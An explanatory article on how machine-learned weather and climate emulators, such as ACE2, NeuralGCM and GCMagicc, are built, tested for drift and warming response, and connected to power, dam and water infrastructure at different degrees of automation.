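# Machine learning in climate modelling and climate infrastructure: how the systems are built, assured and overseen

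## Climate models, climate infrastructure and the points where machine learning enters

Climate infrastructure consists of the facilities that observe and predict weather and climate, and the physical systems that people run in response, such as power grids, reservoirs, flood barriers and water works. For most of their history, both ran on equations and rules that scientists and engineers wrote by hand. In machine learning, a program instead adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches a body of data. Such programs now forecast the weather and imitate climate models, and some are built into the equipment that runs pumps, gates and generators.

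A wrong forecast has no effect until somebody acts on it, but a program that controls infrastructure can act on its own errors directly, for example by moving a floodgate. Trusting a forecasting program therefore requires different evidence from trusting a control program, so it helps to know how climate models and infrastructure work before asking where machine learning fits.

### How a climate model steps forward

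A general circulation model (GCM) is a computer model that steps the equations of atmosphere or ocean motion forward on a grid. GFDL's *Climate Modeling*, an introduction from the US laboratory whose scientists developed the first coupled ocean-atmosphere model, describes the routine. The model divides the globe into three-dimensional cells and holds a set of numbers for each one: temperature, wind, humidity and so on. It computes how fast each number is changing, assumes that this rate holds for a short interval, updates every cell and starts again. In symbols:

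x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · F(x(t), b)

Here x is the set of numbers in all the cells, F is the rate of change that the physics gives, and b stands for conditions imposed from outside, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Working models use more careful arithmetic, but the loop is the same.

According to Penn State's *How do GCMs Work?*, the program starts each time step by calculating the pressure in each cell from its temperature, humidity and (in the ocean) salinity. It then uses the pressure and the Earth's rotation to calculate velocities, and uses those to calculate how much heat and moisture each cell passes to its neighbours. A step typically covers a few minutes. At ten minutes a step, thirty simulated years take about 1.6 million steps.

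Some clouds are too small for a climate model's grid to represent. LMD's *4.2 How does a climate model work?*, from a French meteorology laboratory, gives the width of a climate model's grid boxes as about 100 km. Weather models have finer grids, but these are still too coarse. *CLUBB-SILHS* (2017), which describes a widely discussed cloud scheme, gives about 10 km as a plausible spacing for a global weather model and notes that some clouds are only 1 km wide. Those small clouds reflect sunlight and carry heat and moisture upwards, so a model that left them out would get the energy budget wrong.

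Modellers therefore use a parameterisation, which is a formula or learned function that approximates the effects of processes too small for the grid. A cloud and rain parameterisation takes the average conditions in a box and, without representing individual clouds, estimates how much water vapour condenses, how much of the condensed water falls as rain, and how much of the rain evaporates on the way down.

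Shrinking the boxes would not remove the need for parameterisation, at least on any computer now in prospect. Carbon Brief (2018) gives a rule of thumb that doubling a model's spatial resolution takes around ten times the computing power. Going from 100 km to 1 km takes between six and seven doublings, and so several million times the computing power. Even 1 km boxes would be too large to resolve all the turbulence. DeWitt (2026) points out in *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics* that turbulent motion in the atmosphere runs from about ten thousand kilometres down to about a millimetre. A model with boxes 3 km wide and 0.2 km deep would still have to parameterise some 10¹⁸ millimetre-scale circulations in every box.

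It is also the oldest entry point for machine learning. *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (Bracco et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways a parameterisation can be wrong. If the formula has the right shape but the wrong constants, machine learning can estimate better constants from observations or very detailed simulations. If the formula itself is wrong, a program can learn the whole relationship from data. The second fix is more ambitious, and it puts a learned function inside the loop, where the model calls it at every step.

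### Forecasting the weather and projecting the climate

Weather forecasts and climate projections use the same equations for different tasks. A weather forecast is an initial-value problem, so the answer depends mostly on the starting state of the atmosphere, x(0) in the formula above. A climate projection estimates the response to a change in the forcing, b.

The distinction rests on how chaotic systems behave. The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, explains that tiny differences in the starting state of such a system grow into large differences later. This limits forecasts of the exact state on a given day, but the system's statistics can still be predictable if we know how outside conditions change. Climate, in the narrow sense, consists of those statistics, such as the mean and variability of temperature and rain, traditionally taken over 30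 years.

The climate.gov explainer *Why should I trust scientists’ climate projections for 50 or 100 years* says that climate models aim to project, for example, Chicago's average August high over the whole of the 2030s, not its high on 15 August 2035. That average depends on things like the composition of the atmosphere and hardly at all on this week's weather.

The IPCC also distinguishes between climate predictions and climate projections. A climate prediction starts from a particular state of the climate system and estimates how the climate will evolve over seasons, years or a decade. A climate projection is the simulated response to a scenario, such as one of future emissions, that may or may not occur.

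Forecasters can check a learned model's five-day forecasts against what happened, every day of the year, but nobody can yet check its projections of the 2060s. Good forecast scores are therefore weak evidence about a model's projections.

### Reanalysis, the training record

Most learned weather models get their data from a reanalysis, a gridded record of past weather made by fitting a physical model to observations. Observations alone have gaps and errors, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reruns short forecasts of past weather with one modern model and blends each with the observations from that time. This blending is called data assimilation. Each blend is the starting point for the next short forecast, and so on through the decades. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* calls the results "maps without gaps".

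ERA5, ECMWF's fifth reanalysis, is the most widely used reanalysis. It provides hourly values from 1940 onward at a resolution of roughly 30 km, and new data are added about five days behind real time. According to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), most current learned weather models were trained on it, including the centre's own Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). A successor, ERA6, is due in 2027.

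ERA5 is partly a model product. It follows observations closely where they are dense and relies on the physical model where they are sparse, as in many early years. Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* notes that the dataset comes with an uncertainty estimate that helps users tell which is the case. A program trained on ERA5 can learn the physical model's errors along with the weather.

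### Emulators and rollouts

An emulator is a model trained to reproduce the output of a slower physical model or a record of past weather. The IPCC also uses the word for simplified physical models that involve no learning. Most emulators are built with supervised learning, in which a program receives inputs paired with correct outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring its answers closer to the correct ones. For a weather emulator, the input might be the atmosphere at noon in ERA5 and the correct output the atmosphere at six that evening.

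Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, write the emulator as a function f with adjustable numbers θ, which maps the state in n grid cells to the state in those cells a step later, typically between half an hour and twelve hours on. In practice the function usually gives the change:

x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + f_θ(x(t))

Designs differ in n, the number of grid cells the function handles. When n = 1, the function can serve as a parameterisation inside a conventional model. The result is a hybrid model, which solves the equations of large-scale motion and learns the remaining processes. When n equals the number of cells on the globe, the function replaces the atmospheric model entirely. The next section covers the architectures that do this.

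To simulate a long period, researchers run the learned model repeatedly on its own output, a process called a rollout. Simulating thirty years at six-hour steps takes about 44,000 passes, and each pass carries forward the errors of all the earlier ones. A bias too small to notice in a three-day forecast can grow until the simulation drifts or fails.

An emulator's purpose also affects how thoroughly scientists can check it. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emulators that replicate a physical model from those that extend it, for example by sharpening its resolution or correcting its biases. Scientists can test a replica with the same diagnostics as the original, though it will reproduce the original's faults. An extension has no exact counterpart to compare it with. Of 60 papers that cited ACE2, an emulator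 of the global atmosphere, Schmidt and colleagues found only two that used it in a concrete application to produce new knowledge. This is a single citation count for a single model, but it suggests that learned climate models have so far changed planning less than research on methods.

### From the sensor to the control room

The other side of climate infrastructure is operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, lists industrial control systems and building automation as examples and says OT is present in all critical infrastructures.

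Engineers often sort this equipment with the Purdue Model, a ladder of levels that runs from the machinery up to the head office. The version here follows joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, two government cyber-security agencies in the United States and Australia. A reservoir makes the levels concrete:

- Level 0 holds the field devices: the gauge that measures the water and the motor that lifts the gate.
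- Level 1 holds local controllers, small rugged computers that regulate one process automatically. One of them keeps the gate at the opening it has been given.
- Level 2 is local supervision. Here supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software gathers the readings and shows them to operators on a screen.
- Level 3 covers the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings.
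- Levels 4 and 5 are the company's ordinary business networks.

Predictive learned models are mostly used at Levels 0 to 3, where they flag failing equipment or support an operator's decision. Language models are mostly used at Levels 4 and 5, where they work on data the company has exported from the plant. People have less time to step in at lower levels. A planner at Level 4 may have a week, while a controller at Level 1 may act many times a second.

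Reinforcement learning also matters for climate infrastructure. In this method, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a state (say, the water level and expected inflow), takes an action (a gate opening) and gets a reward (a score for power generated, minus a penalty for flooding). Its policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts π to raise the expected total of future rewards, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where γ is a number slightly below one that gives later rewards less weight. Because training optimises only this reward, the policy may harm things the designers left out of it.

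A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, trained on large amounts of text, to choose steps towards a goal and carry them out through other software. It might read an alarm log, query a database and draft a work order. Developers usually build some randomness into the output, so the same request can produce different steps.

### Five degrees of authority

For safety, how a program learned matters less than what its output can do. The table lists five levels of authority the output can have, from least to most, with illustrative examples.

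| Degree of authority | What happens to the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | People read it and draw their own conclusions | A learned weather model issues a wind forecast |
| Recommendation | The system proposes an action, which a person carries out or ignores | A maintenance program advises engineers to take a generator out of service |
| Action after approval | The system carries out its proposal once a person accepts it | A program drafts a schedule of gate openings and sends it to the gates when the operator confirms |
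| Action under supervision | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can take over | A learned controller adjusts pump speeds in a water works with an operator at the screen |
| Unsupervised closed-loop control | The system acts with nobody watching each action | A local controller shifts electrical load between two circuits |

The important boundary is between action after approval and action under supervision. Systems below it are advisory, so a person must act before anything physical changes. Systems above it use closed-loop control, in which the output moves equipment without a person approving each action. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly distinguish passive from active systems, and warn that problems in active systems can escalate before operators notice them.

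The degree of automation depends on how a model is installed rather than on the model itself. The same inflow forecast can be displayed on a screen for a hydrologist to interpret, or an engineer can connect it to the gate controller as part of a closed loop.

### One storm, from forecast to floodgate

Suppose an autumn storm is five days from a coast with a large wind farm, and a hydropower reservoir sits in the hills above a town.

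The national weather service assimilates the latest observations and runs its forecast. A learned model may do the entire forecasting step. The model provides information, and the weather service is responsible for any warning it issues, whichever model it used.

Two days ahead, the grid operator has to plan dispatch, meaning which power stations will run and at what output, so that supply matches demand. Learned components may convert the wind forecast into an expected output from the wind farm and estimate how much electricity people will use. Because turbines shut down in very high wind, a small error in the forecast wind speed can make the difference between predicting nearly full output and predicting none. Optimisation software then proposes a plan, control-room staff approve it, and the grid operator is responsible for the result. If the operator lets the software send routine adjustments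 to generators automatically, a forecast that the weather service issued only as information now drives closed-loop control.

At the dam, a learned model may predict the inflow and recommend releasing water early to make room for it. Releasing too little risks a flood in the town, while releasing too much wastes water and electricity if the rain falls elsewhere. The dam's operator makes this decision and is accountable for it, normally within operating rules set by the owner and public authorities. A Level 1 controller then moves the gate.

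When a tree falls across a power line, protective equipment disconnects the line in a fraction of a second, with no person involved. Responsibility lies with the engineers who chose the settings and the company that put the equipment into service. The same would be true if a learned controller disconnected the line. CISA and ASD's ACSC write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Functional safety is the part of physical safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Which people are responsible varies between countries and contracts.

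Long before the storm formed, the dam's designers chose the size of its spillway, the channel that carries off water the reservoir cannot hold. Climate projections inform such choices. GFDL lists water management and urban planning among their uses, and UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research, cites the long lead time of a dam as a reason to look far ahead. If the projection understated future rainfall, the spillway will be too small for every great storm in the dam's life, and even a perfect five-day forecast can only reduce the damage.

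An error in a climate projection can shape decisions for decades. Other scientists have years to catch it before infrastructure based on the projection is built, but it may take decades of weather observations to confirm the error. An error in a system that controls infrastructure can do harm in seconds, and although it is apparent at once, it is usually too late for control-room operators to stop it.

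## How learned climate models are built

The three main kinds of learned climate model are full emulators of the atmosphere, hybrid models and scenario emulators. A scenario emulator predicts maps of regional climate directly from emissions, or the forcing they cause, without simulating day-to-day weather.

The learned part is usually a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic. It can have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training determines their values.

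### ACE2, a full emulator

The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, develops a family of emulators called ACE. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2*, describe the second version, which has about 450 million parameters and moves the global atmosphere forward six hours at a time:

x(t + 1) = f(x(t), forcing(t))

The state x consists of 38 maps with grid cells about 100 km wide. Thirty-two of them give the temperature, moisture and two horizontal wind components in eight layers of air. The other six describe conditions at or near the surface, such as pressure. The forcing consists of inputs supplied by the user: sea surface temperature, sea ice, sunlight, the amount of carbon dioxide, and fixed maps of land and mountains. The network also outputs rainfall, radiation and other quantities that people want to know but that are not used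 in the next step.

The function f is a network called a spherical Fourier neural operator. It splits each map into waves of different lengths wrapped around the globe, much as one can split a sound into pitches. It then applies a separate set of learned weights to the waves of each length and adds the results together to form a new map. Between these operations, small networks process each grid cell separately. Working with waves lets a single pass carry information across the planet.

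Training reduces a loss, a measure of error. ACE2's loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted maps and the correct ones. For variables the model carries forward, the team first divides each error by the amount that variable typically changes in six hours, so that errors in slowly changing variables still affect the loss. The team adds up the loss over two steps, the second of which starts from the network's own first output, so training includes some inputs that already contain the network's errors.

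Accuracy over twelve hours does not guarantee a realistic climate over ten years, so the ACE2 team used longer simulations to choose the final parameters. After each pass through the training data, it ran eight five-year simulations and measured the error in their averages. It also trained four copies of the model from different random starting values and kept the best. Of the four copies trained on a physical model's output, one reproduced the yearly record of global averages much less well than the others. Anyone who retrains ACE2 should therefore expect to repeat this selection.

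### Corrections for mass and moisture

A network trained only to reduce its errors is not constrained to obey the laws of physics. In the first version of ACE, average surface pressure drifted, meaning the simulated atmosphere was gaining or losing air. The global moisture budget was also off by up to 0.1 mm of water a day at individual time steps.

ACE2 has a correction module that adjusts the network's output after every step. It works in this order:

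1. It sets any negative moisture, rainfall or radiation to zero.
2. It adds the same small amount to the surface pressure everywhere, so that the total mass of dry air stays constant.
3. It multiplies rainfall everywhere by one number, so that global rain equals global evaporation minus any increase in the water held in the air.
4. It recalculates how much moisture the winds carried into or out of each column of air, so that every column's budget balances too.

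The third step can be written as

P′ = P · ⟨E − ΔW/Δt⟩ / ⟨P⟩

where P is rainfall, E is evaporation, W is the water in the air column and the angle brackets stand for a global average. Suppose that evaporation averages 3.0 mm a day, the air holds as much water as before, and the network produces 3.1 mm of rain. The module then multiplies the rainfall in every cell by 3.0/3.1, a cut of about 3 per cent.

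The team applies these corrections before computing the loss, so the network learns with them in place. The corrections guarantee the totals but not the location of the rain. ACE2 has no such correction for energy. Watt-Meyer and colleagues explain that the energy budget is more complicated, and that physical models, including the one they emulate, have significant energy errors themselves.

### From one outcome to a range of outcomes

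Training on squared error makes the output too smooth. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring cells, with equal chances, and leave the other dry. A forecast of 20 mm in one cell and none in the other has a squared error, summed over both cells, of 0 if it is right and 800 if it is wrong, or 400 on average. A forecast of 10 mm in both cells always has a squared error of 200. Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though the rain never falls evenly on both cells.

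McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, deal with this by making the emulator random. ACE2.5-ERA5 takes in fresh random noise at every step, so each run is one possible history of the weather. In training, the model makes two predictions, U and U′, from the same starting state. The main part of the loss compares them with the true value V:

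½(|U − V| + |U′ − V|) − ½|U − U′|

The first part rewards predictions close to the truth. The part after the minus sign rewards predictions that differ from each other, which removes the incentive to give the average every time. A smaller term applies the same score to the waves that make up each map. When the team left that term out, small-scale noise spread through the simulation, and the error in ten-year average temperature rose from 0.20 K to 0.94 K. (A kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius.)

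The change made the simulated rainfall considerably sharper. At the finest scales the grid can represent, waves of roughly 220 to 400 km, ACE2 retains 36 per cent of the rainfall variation in its ERA5 training data and ACE2.5-ERA5 retains 86 per cent. The new model also takes daily steps instead of six-hourly ones. It has a tenth as many parameters because the team greatly reduced the number of weights that act on the waves.

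A set of runs from a random model is called an ensemble. For weather forecasts, the ensemble's spread is a good measure of uncertainty here, matching the actual error to within 4 per cent from the third day. It is not yet a good measure for climate, because the observed global temperature of a given year falls outside the range of the runs too often. McGibbon and colleagues therefore advise against treating the spread as climate uncertainty.

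### The arithmetic of drift

An emulator that advances in six-hour steps takes about 146,100 steps to simulate a century. If it made the air 0.0001 K too warm at every step and nothing removed the error, the air would be 14.6 K too warm by the end of the century. Over a ten-day forecast, the same error would add up to only 0.004 K.

Real emulators avoid this outcome because errors do not simply add up. A rough model is

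e(n + 1) = a · e(n) + b

where e(n) is the error after n steps, b is the new error that each step adds, and a is the fraction of the old error that survives a step. If a equals 1, the error grows in a straight line, as in the calculation above. If a is greater than 1, each error feeds the next and the simulation blows up. If a is less than 1, the error levels off at b/(1 − a). For instance, if the simulated atmosphere sheds a 120th of any temperature error at each step, which corresponds to a timescale of 30 days, then a bias of 0.0001 K per step levels off at 0.012 K.

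Some of this damping comes from the climate itself. Air that is too warm loses more heat to space and to the sea beneath it, and an emulator trained on real weather can learn that behaviour. Much of the damping also comes from the sea surface temperatures that the user supplies. ACE2 receives the observed values at every step, and because the sea covers about 70 per cent of the globe, the temperature of the air above it cannot drift far.

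For other quantities, no physical process corrects the error. If an emulator creates a little extra air, that air stays, so a equals 1 and the error accumulates. This is why conservation corrections matter for long runs, and why air pressure drifted in the first ACE.

With these measures, the drift can become very small. McGibbon and colleagues ran ACE2.5-ERA5 for 1,000 years, or about 365,000 daily steps, while repeating the same average year of sea temperatures. The average amount of water in the air, about 24 mm, changed by less than 0.05 mm over the whole run. Although the run was long, the prescribed sea temperatures made the test easier by limiting how far the simulation could drift.

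More training does not reliably reduce drift. McGibbon and colleagues stopped training while the forecasts were still improving, because further training made the multi-decade climate of some copies worse. They also tried a network twice as wide, which forecast the weather better but had an error of 0.59 K in ten-year average temperature, compared with 0.20 K for the narrower network. Next-day forecast skill mostly measures b, while the long-run climate also depends on a.

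### Hybrid models and the trouble with training offline

The usual way to learn a parameterisation for a hybrid climate model is to run a very detailed simulation, average its output over the boxes of a coarser grid, and train a network to predict the effect of clouds and convection (rising warm air) from the average conditions in each column. This is called offline training because the network learns apart from the climate model that will use it. A programmer then installs the network in that model in place of the old cloud formula.

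A network can score very well offline and still make the climate model fail. Suppose it gives slightly too much heating in moist air. The heated air rises and draws in more moist air, and the network then produces even more heating. Within days the column may be in a state that never appeared in the training data, where the network's output can be almost anything. The offline test could not have revealed this, because all its inputs came from the detailed simulation and so were unaffected by the network's earlier errors.

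Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, cite this lack of coupling as a likely cause of instability and drift in earlier hybrid models. Most of those models had worked only in simplified settings, such as a planet covered entirely by ocean. With realistic geography, learned corrections had reduced some errors in very coarse models, but the results were still much worse than those of the best conventional models.

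Their own model, NeuralGCM, comes from Google and trains the network inside the running simulation. Each step has the form

x(t + Δt) = S(x(t), N_θ(x(t)))

Here S is the dynamical core, the part of the program that solves the equations of air motion, and N_θ is a neural network with parameters θ. The network processes one vertical column of air at a time. It uses the column's temperature, wind, moisture and cloud, plus sunlight and the state of the sea surface, to estimate how quickly the unresolved processes are changing each variable. The core adds these rates to those from its own equations and advances the simulation by one time step. In the coarsest version, with cells 2.8° (about 300 km) wide, each step covers 12 simulated minutes, and the program recalculates the network's rates once every simulated hour.

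ERA5 records the state of the atmosphere but not the correct heating rate from clouds, so the only way to evaluate the network is to run the whole model for a while and compare the result with the weather that followed. To improve the network, the training algorithm must calculate how a small change in each parameter would have altered that result. The effect of each change passes through the core at every step, so the algorithm must trace it back through the core as well.

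Kochkov and colleagues made the solver differentiable by writing it in a programming system that automatically computes the derivative of every operation. The training algorithm can then use the chain rule to work backwards from the forecast error, through hundreds of steps, to each parameter in θ. Conventional climate models generally cannot provide these derivatives. The team began with 6- or 12-hour forecasts because the model was at first too inaccurate for longer ones to be useful, then gradually lengthened them to three days for most versions and five for the stochastic version. The loss includes a penalty for errors that persist on average, and filters inside the solver remove small-scale noise that would otherwise build up.

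In the final stage of training, Ai2's ACE2.5-ERA5 runs for three daily steps, but the algorithm scores each step separately and does not trace errors back from one step to the previous one. McGibbon and colleagues argue that tracing errors back can favour a worse first step if it improves the score of a later one. When they trained a deterministic version of ACE2 that way, faint bands appeared in the humidity high in the atmosphere, and these disappeared when they stopped tracing errors between steps. A full emulator can do without this tracing because ERA5 supplies the right answer for every step, whereas NeuralGCM's network has no such answer to learn from.

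### How stable NeuralGCM is

Training through the solver helped a great deal, but it did not make the model reliably stable. Kochkov and colleagues started 37 forty-year simulations with observed sea temperatures, and 22 reached the end. Those 22 followed the observed warming and had smaller errors in average air temperature about 1.5 km up than the conventional models the team compared them with. But a planner cannot use a model that fails in about four runs in ten, and judging it only by the runs that finished may make it look more accurate than it is.

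The developers later provided a simple correction that holds global average surface pressure fixed, much as ACE2 does for dry air. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator* (2025) reports that all 37 runs from 1980 to 2023 stayed stable with this correction. This is consistent with how drift accumulates, since nothing else restores the total air mass.

Newer versions of NeuralGCM also learn from satellite measurements of rainfall, but they have been less stable. *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models* (Pallotta, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested several learned models with the diagnostics that climate scientists apply to conventional ones. ACE2 and the original NeuralGCM with its pressure correction each produced ten usable runs. Of the two rainfall versions, the one that predicts only the difference between rain and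 evaporation had three runs still stable at the end of 2014, and the one that predicts rainfall directly had none. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) reports that its stable model was the best of several trained from different random starting values.

*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) notes that NeuralGCM has no input for greenhouse gases or for aerosols, the fine particles that reflect or absorb sunlight. This further limits it as a climate model, because warming can enter the model only through the sea temperatures that the user supplies.

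### Adding an ocean

An atmosphere model that needs observed sea temperatures cannot simulate the future on its own, because those observations do not yet exist. It also cannot produce El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, which arises from interaction between the air and the sea. Some teams have attached a simplified ocean to their emulator, either a single well-mixed layer or a network that predicts only the surface. Duncan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SamudrACE*, judge such oceans too simple to reproduce El Niño accurately, and join ACE2 to Samudra, a learned ocean model with 19 layers.

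The two emulators, ACE2 for the atmosphere and Samudra for the ocean, run alternately. ACE2 runs for 20 six-hour steps while the sea surface stays fixed. A program called a coupler then averages the heat, water and wind stress that reached the sea over those five days. Samudra uses these averages to take a single five-day step, then returns a new sea surface temperature and a new map of sea ice to ACE2.

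The team had trained each half with correct data from the other, so errors appeared as soon as it connected them. The error in average surface temperature was initially 2.27 K. It fell to 0.36 K after the team trained the ocean model further while it was connected to ACE2, whose weights were kept fixed. Finally, the team trained both models together. The finished model runs stably for centuries and produces realistic El Niño variability.

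SamudrACE was trained on a simulation of the pre-industrial climate in which greenhouse gases never change. It therefore shows that two learned components can run together without drifting apart, but it does not project warming.

### Downscaling

Grid cells 100 km wide are too coarse for studying a single town's river. Learned downscaling uses a network to add local detail to a coarse map. The network trains on pairs of maps of the same weather, one coarse and one fine. Many fine patterns can match one coarse map, so recent versions often use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible fine map remains. Each run gives a different plausible map. McGibbon and colleagues mention work that combines a version of ACE that includes randomness with a diffusion downscaler, with training data from a physical model fine enough to simulate individual storms.

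A downscaler cannot correct large-scale errors in the emulator's output. If the emulator places a storm track too far north, the downscaler will add convincing detail to rain in the wrong place. The downscaler also needs input with realistic variation, and ACE2's rainfall was so smooth that it was hard to downscale.

### From emissions to regional climate

*GCMagicc v1* (Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario emulator for planners who may want to know how a region's climate would change under a new set of national pledges, with hundreds of runs to show the rare extremes. The emulator produces monthly maps of ten variables, including temperature, rainfall, humidity, wind and sunlight, on cells about 100 km wide.

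The chain begins with MAGICC, a simple physical climate model that treats the world in terms of a few global quantities. MAGICC takes a scenario and calculates the forcing from greenhouse gases, aerosols, ozone, volcanoes and the sun, along with the smoothed global temperature and the rate at which the planet is taking up heat. GCMagicc then turns these numbers into maps:

y(m) = g(F(m), T(m), earlier maps, noise)

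where y(m) is the set of maps for month m, F is the forcing and T stands for the two global indicators. The network draws a very coarse map first and refines it in stages. Earlier months enter at the coarse stages, so that a dry spell can persist. The random noise makes each run different.

This design is less prone to drift than a model that simulates the weather, because a century takes 1,200 monthly steps instead of 146,100 shorter ones, and MAGICC supplies a new global temperature every month. But global warming in GCMagicc is only as accurate as MAGICC's estimate of it. The team calibrates MAGICC to the IPCC's assessed range, but some scenarios are still off by up to 0.46 °C at the edges of that range.

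The network learned from ERA5 and the output of 32 conventional climate models in CMIP6, an international comparison project. One of its inputs is a label for the climate model, so the network can learn each model's behaviour separately. The network needs no retraining for a new scenario if the forcing stays within or near the range of its training data. Meinshausen and colleagues have not tested it on pathways with unusual mixtures of forcing, such as strong changes in aerosols.

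The GCMagicc team tested it on the severe Iranian drought of 2025. The median probability of a drought at least that bad was 29 per cent with human influence included and zero with natural causes alone. The zero calls for some caution because droughts that last for years depend on slow natural swings in the climate, and the team reports that GCMagicc does not yet match the strength and timing of those swings in observations or conventional models. If the simulated swings are too weak, natural droughts will look rarer than they are.

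### Speed and its price

The table compares the main systems, using figures from their developers. One degree is about 111 km at the equator. Speeds are in simulated years per day on a single specialised chip. The chips and test conditions differ, so only large differences in speed are meaningful.

| System | Grid and time step | Training data | Speed | Long runs reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
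| ACE2 | 1°, 6 hours | ERA5 or a physical atmosphere model | About 1,500 | 1,000 years | Watt-Meyer and colleagues |
| ACE2.5-ERA5 | 1°, 1 day | ERA5, 1940–2025, with some years withheld | About 4,400 | 1,000 years | McGibbon and colleagues |
| NeuralGCM, coarsest version | 2.8°, 12 minutes | ERA5, 1979–2017 | About 960 | 40 years | Kochkov and colleagues |
| SamudrACE | 1°, 6 hours (air) and 5 days (sea) | 155 years of a physical climate model | About 1,500 | 200 years | Duncan and colleagues |
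| GCMagicc | 1°, 1 month | 32 physical climate models and ERA5 | Needs no specialised chip | Multi-decade scenarios | Meinshausen and colleagues |

CM4, the physical model that SamudrACE imitates, simulates 16 years a day on 6,399 processor cores. Duncan and colleagues estimate that SamudrACE uses 3,750 times less energy. Part of the saving comes from its coarser grid. CM4 has 33 layers of air and 75 of ocean, with ocean cells a quarter of a degree wide, while SamudrACE has 8 layers of air and 19 of ocean, with one-degree cells throughout.

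These speeds exclude the computing time needed for training, which varies enormously. ACE2.5-ERA5 took 193 chip-hours, against 914 for ACE2, and a version with 4° cells took 18. The coarsest NeuralGCM needed 16 chips for a day. The finest, with 0.7° cells, needed 256 chips for three weeks, or about 129,000 chip-hours. Kochkov and colleagues used the coarser versions for their climate runs, partly because they had enough computing power to train many of them in the search for a stable one.

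Producing the training data also takes energy. Published figures allow a rough estimate of the total for the version of ACE2 that imitates a physical atmosphere model. The physical model uses 8.25 kWh per simulated year, so the roughly 174 years that the team ran used about 1.4 MWh. Four training runs, each of four and a half days on eight chips, used about 2.4 MWh if each chip drew 700 watts, the rate that ACE2's own energy figure implies. ACE2 uses 0.011 kWh per simulated year. Compared with running the physical model, it therefore saves as much energy as its data and training used after about 470 simulated years, which one chip can run in less than eight hours. The estimate leaves out cooling, failed experiments and the decades of work behind the physical model.

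Training data for a coupled model takes more computing time to produce. The 200-year CM4 simulation used for SamudrACE would take about 1.9 million core-hours at the published speed. Shorter records can be enough for some purposes. *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026) mentions LUCIE, a small atmospheric emulator that can learn from as little as two years of ERA5. Duncan and colleagues found that average conditions stabilised with short records, but El Niño required long ones.

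For a scenario emulator, observations cannot replace these simulations, because there are no observations of the future climate. GCMagicc depends on CMIP6 runs of 32 climate models, which modelling centres around the world had already completed. Generating another thousand futures with it takes very little computation, but any error that all 32 models share will probably appear in every one of those futures.

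## Whether a learned model holds in a climate it has not seen

Out-of-distribution conditions are those unlike a model's training data, such as a warmer climate or an unprecedented storm. Climate projection nearly always involves them, because people want projections for a climate that differs from the one on record. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that the difference is already measurable. They compared ERA5's monthly temperature, rainfall, moisture and mid-level pressure in 1979–1988 with later periods, and the statistical evidence of a change was stronger for later periods.

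Researchers who report that a learned model works in a new climate may mean any of four things. C(b) is the average climate under forcing b.

- Numerical stability means that the simulation keeps running and its values stay within physical bounds.
- A realistic average climate means that the model's C(b) is close to the true one.
- A correct response means that the change, C(b + Δb) − C(b), is close to the true change when the forcing shifts by Δb.
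- Correct extremes means that rare values are right too, such as the wettest day in three years.

A model can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, cBottle, an emulator from the chip company NVIDIA, generates each hour's atmosphere from the month's sea surface temperatures without using the hour before. Errors therefore cannot accumulate and make it drift, but its response to warming is poor, as the next test shows.

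A model can also get the change in temperature right while getting each climate wrong. If it is 2 °C too cold in both today's climate and a warmer one, the warming it predicts is exactly right. *ACE2-SOM* (Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reports roughly this for a physical model with very coarse cells. The model's errors in each climate were large, but they mostly cancelled when one climate was subtracted from the other, and the typical error in its map of warming was below 0.6 K.

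### Warming the sea by 2 °C

The standard test of how an atmosphere model responds to warming is to run it with ordinary sea surface temperatures, run it again with the same amount added everywhere, and compare the two runs. *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (Zhang, 2025) applies this test to cBottle, ACE2 and a version of NeuralGCM that predicts rainfall, using a 2 K increase and ten-year runs. The reference is AM4, a physical model from GFDL.

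All three learned models had trained on ERA5, and all three reproduced today's average temperature and rainfall reasonably well. Their responses to the warmer sea differed much more:

| Effect of warming the sea by 2 K | AM4 (physical) | NeuralGCM (hybrid) | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land warms more than sea | Yes | Yes | No, some land cools | No |
| Extra warming high above the tropics | Yes | Yes | Much too weak | Much too weak |
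| Rise in the heaviest daily rain in the tropics, per K | 4.6% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Net energy the planet loses to space | Rises | No output to check | Rises too little | Falls |

cBottle's energy result is physically impossible for a stable planet. A warmer planet has to lose more energy to space, or warming would cause further warming without limit. Runaway warming did not occur in this test because the sea temperatures were fixed, but it would have if they had been free to respond.

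Zhang then warmed only patches of the ocean, and cBottle's energy budget responded plausibly. The training record includes El Niño events, which resemble those patches, but nothing like an ocean that is 2 K warmer everywhere. Good results for one kind of warming may therefore not apply to another.

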